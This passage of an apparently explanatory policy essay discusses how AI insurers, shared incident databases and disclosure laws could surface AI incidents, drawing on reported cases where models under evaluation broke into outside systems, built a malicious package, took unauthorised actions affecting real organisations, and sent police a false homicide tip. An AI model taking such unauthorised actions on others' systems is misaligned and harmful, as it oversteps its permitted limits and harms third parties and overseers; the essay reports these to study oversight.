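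An insurer that relied on the July explanation might have asked only for better isolation of test systems. After the September explanation, it would also have had reason to ask how the models behaved when they were unsure whether a target was real. A notice clause should therefore require updates as an investigation continues, as well as a first report.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police did little damage, which raises a different problem. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was trying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a police site about unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it had seen someone matching "the description", although the page did not describe anyone. Anthropic had told it not to create accounts, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but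 had not prohibited submitting forms.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. A lawsuit was unlikely, so the clause would probably not have required a report.

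| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic published it | Would the clause have required a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins | From April | By 24 July | 30 July | Probably, soon after 24 July |
| A fourth break-in | January | August | 9 September | Probably, in August |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | Probably not |

A stricter clause could cover any unintended action on someone else's system and require the developer to report it within 72 hours of discovering it. The insurer would then have heard about the false tip by 1 October, six days before the police did. But no deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened the ten weeks before Anthropic noticed the tip. To do that, the insurer would have to require the developer to monitor its tests more closely.

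Under ordinary insurance terms, the insurer would have told the public nothing about these incidents. Anthropic published much more than an insurer normally would, including a transcript of Mythos 5 building the malicious package. Still, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) did not name the organisations in its cases, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. An insurer publishing incident data would have to respect similar requests.

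An outside tester can also publish what it finds. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on its own tests of Mythos 5, and its report did not depend on Anthropic's lawyers or on any insurer's notice clause. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

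### How other industries share incident data

Insurers and safety bodies in medicine, cybersecurity and aviation have found ways to share sensitive reports.

| | Closed Claims Project | CyberAcuView | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | American malpractice insurers | Major cyber insurers | Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics |
| What the organisers remove | Names of patients, doctors and hospitals | Details of individual insurers' business, by combining their data | Names and other identifying details |
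| What they publish | Medical research and safety advice | Analysis mainly for members | A public database and safety bulletins |
| Measured effect | Fewer deaths and severe injuries, though other changes helped | No clear measure yet | Widely credited with improving safety, but hard to separate from other improvements |

Rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s led insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists to create the Closed Claims Project. Anaesthetists read insurers' files on closed claims and record the medical details on a standard form. They can then look for patterns across many hospitals, such as brain damage in patients whose lack of oxygen nobody noticed in time.

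Trout and colleagues report that deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56 to 32 percent, and insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for those who adopted the recommended practices. Better monitors, drugs and training also reached hospitals during this period. The project helped spread some of these improvements, but it probably did not cause the whole tenfold fall in deaths.

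Using only closed claims avoids much of the legal problem, because nobody can use the file to win a lawsuit that has already ended. But malpractice cases can last for years, and an AI insurer that waited that long would publish lessons about models that few people still used.

Insurers founded CyberAcuView in 2021, during a surge in ransomware claims, after years of guarding their own data. Its founding shows that competitors can agree to share data when losses get bad enough. Members receive analysis of their combined claims, but a hospital that wants to know which security measures work can't look up the results.

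The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports of mistakes that may never lead to an insurance claim. NASA runs it for the American aviation regulator and has no power to punish pilots. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots therefore have a reason to report a near miss even if nobody else saw it. An AI engineer who noticed a model working around a restriction might use a similar system, especially if the engineer's employer preferred not to disclose it.

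### A shared database of AI incidents

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents. Each entry would describe the model and version involved, whether it was in use or still being tested, the type of harm, the estimated cost and the cause, if known. It could also include redacted transcripts and logs of the tools an agent used.

Pooling incident records would help insurers detect differences between models that no single insurer could see. Suppose an insurer covers 250 businesses using model A and 250 similar businesses using model B, and receives five claims involving A and ten involving B. If the two models were equally risky, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 30 percent of the time. If ten insurers with similar results combined their records, they would have 50 claims involving A and 100 involving B. Equally risky models would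 produce a gap at least that large less than once in 10,000 times.

The database would need to keep the models' names for this to work. Removing the names of hospitals and banks would protect many of the businesses that report incidents, but it would do little to hide the developer. There are only a few leading AI developers, compared with thousands of anaesthetists, so readers could often guess which developer was involved. Developers would probably share more if insurers kept the detailed entries private and published only the results.

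Trout and colleagues note that the McCarran-Ferguson Act already allows American insurers to pool claims data, so they don't need new competition rules. The main obstacle is that insurers don't want to give up useful data. Insurers would also have to categorize incidents the same way. If one recorded a deleted database as property damage and another as a professional mistake, it would be hard to count how often AI agents deleted databases.

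Researchers can learn something from public reports alone. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) describes Erin Kenneally's study of 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026. Standard cyber protections would not have helped in 329 of them (92 percent), so an insurer that assessed AI systems with its existing cyber questionnaire would miss most of what goes wrong. But Kenneally runs a company that wants to sell AI evidence to underwriters, and public reports probably overrepresent unusual or shocking incidents. They also rarely show how often a system worked without trouble, which an insurer needs to know to estimate how often incidents occur.

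Trout and colleagues propose that insurers encourage or require a structured investigation report before they settle a major claim. This would reverse the usual practice in cyber insurance by giving policyholders a financial reason to write down what happened. Their lawyers would still worry that the report could help people who might sue, so the requirement would work better alongside the proposed new privilege.

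Trout and colleagues do not expect voluntary sharing to be enough. They doubt that developers will reveal near misses that could hurt their reputations, and cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information. They want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents, much as American listed companies must disclose serious cyberattacks. For less serious incidents, they favour a voluntary national database like the one CSIS proposes, open to individual employees as well as companies.

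Some reviewers of the paper worried about the burden of reporting, since a hospital and a bank would need to record very different details and both may already report to their own regulators. The paper therefore suggests that an AI database focus on general kinds of failure. For instance, it could record that an agent ignored an instruction and leave the medical or financial details to the existing systems.

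### What the law already requires

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's rules for these developers have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

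| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Death or injury from a stolen model or a loss of control, catastrophic harm, or certain dangerous deception by a model | Broadly similar incidents | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days |
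| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in an emergency | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 | Yearly reports by the new office | No general right to see individual reports |

The EU has separate reporting rules for businesses that supply AI systems for high-risk uses, such as some medical and hiring tools. Trout and colleagues point out that much of the EU's incident data will be available only to the authorities.

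These laws would probably have revealed little about Anthropic's incidents. The break-ins caused no known deaths or injuries, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal them, so they do not seem to meet California's definition. The European code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the break-ins counted as one, Anthropic would have had to report them by 29 July, but the authorities would not have had to tell the public. The false police tip was probably too minor to fall under any of the three laws.

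An insurer could add information about these smaller incidents, including what they cost, which the developer may not know if its customers bore the losses. It could also help show how common incidents are. If New York's new office receives 12 reports about a model, it can't tell whether that is a lot without knowing how widely people use the model. An insurer that covers 5,000 businesses using the model could calculate what share of them had an incident during the year.

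New York is unusual because the department that will receive developers' reports also regulates insurers. The department could compare the incidents a developer reported with the claims insurers paid and ask about any that were missing, though the law does not require it to.

### What AI insurers could promise

AI insurers could use the 2009 Statement of Principles as a starting point for similar promises, but it dealt mainly with how insurers treated their own policyholders. AI insurers would need to make some promises to the developers they assess and to the public.

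| Commitment | Trade credit precedent | What would be new for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the questions | Yes. The ABI explained what information insurers would request | Questions about near misses and unintended actions |
| Describe the checks | Partly. Insurers explained in general how they assessed risk | A record of which answers someone had checked, and for which model |
| Give reasons for refusal | Yes, when insurers stopped or sharply cut a policyholder's cover | Reasons for new applicants and for developers assessed as suppliers |
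| Hear appeals | Yes, for policyholders | Appeals by assessed developers, with a new test if necessary |
| Publish aggregate data | Partly. Trade bodies publish total claims and cover | Incident rates, reasons for refusal and how much insurers verified |
| Warn the authorities of grave danger | No. Insurers warn their policyholders about weak buyers | A promise to warn the authorities |

An insurer should ask about events, not opinions. "Have you had any serious incidents?" lets a developer decide what counts as serious. The insurer could instead ask whether any of the developer's models had acted on an outside system without permission in the past year, including during tests. That question would cover both the break-ins and the false police tip. Publishing the questions would also show outsiders what an insurer had not asked, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

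The insurer could mark each answer as unchecked, checked by its own staff, or checked by an outside tester, and record the date and model version. With the developer's permission, it could show these marks to the developer's potential customers. A hospital choosing between two AI booking agents could then see that outside testers had examined one, while the other's developer had only filled in a form.

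An AI insurer that refuses cover could say whether it had found a problem, lacked recent information or was short of capital, without revealing trade secrets. Trade credit insurers often leave suppliers to guess why they were refused. The AI insurer should give its reason to the developer as well as to the business that asked for cover, so that the developer can fix any problem the insurer found.

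A developer could lose many customers if several insurers relied on the same test and mistakenly refused cover. The developer should be able to appeal by asking for a new test within a fixed number of days, perhaps from a tester that both sides accept. An appeal could correct a mistake about the model, but it should not force an insurer to take on more risk than it can afford.

Insurers could jointly publish aggregate statistics. For example, they could report that they had refused 12 of 80 applicants, five because of test results, four because of missing evidence and three because the insurer had reached its own limits. They could also publish how many incidents each kind of AI system caused per 1,000 policies. If a figure would reveal something about one developer, they would have to get that developer's consent or leave the figure out. These statistics would be less sensitive than public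 ratings of each company, which trade credit insurers have resisted.

If an insurer's testers discovered that a model already on sale gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, the insurer could, under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, refuse cover and tell nobody else. An insurer that promised to warn the authorities would need an exception in that agreement and legal protection for warnings given in good faith. There is a precedent in British finance, where auditors of banks and insurers must report certain serious problems to regulators, and the law protects them from claims that they broke a confidence.

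This promise could make developers share less and give insurers another reason not to look for problems. It should therefore cover only a serious risk of many deaths or comparable harm, and developers should handle ordinary flaws themselves. The insurer should normally tell the developer first and give it a short time to act, but should contact the authorities at once if waiting could lead to deaths.

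Someone would also have to check whether insurers kept these promises. The 2009 arrangement does not seem to have provided for such checks. An independent reviewer could read a sample of insurers' files each year and publish a short report. The reviewer could see whether an insurer that blamed a refusal on its own lack of capital had actually refused because the developer's model failed a test.
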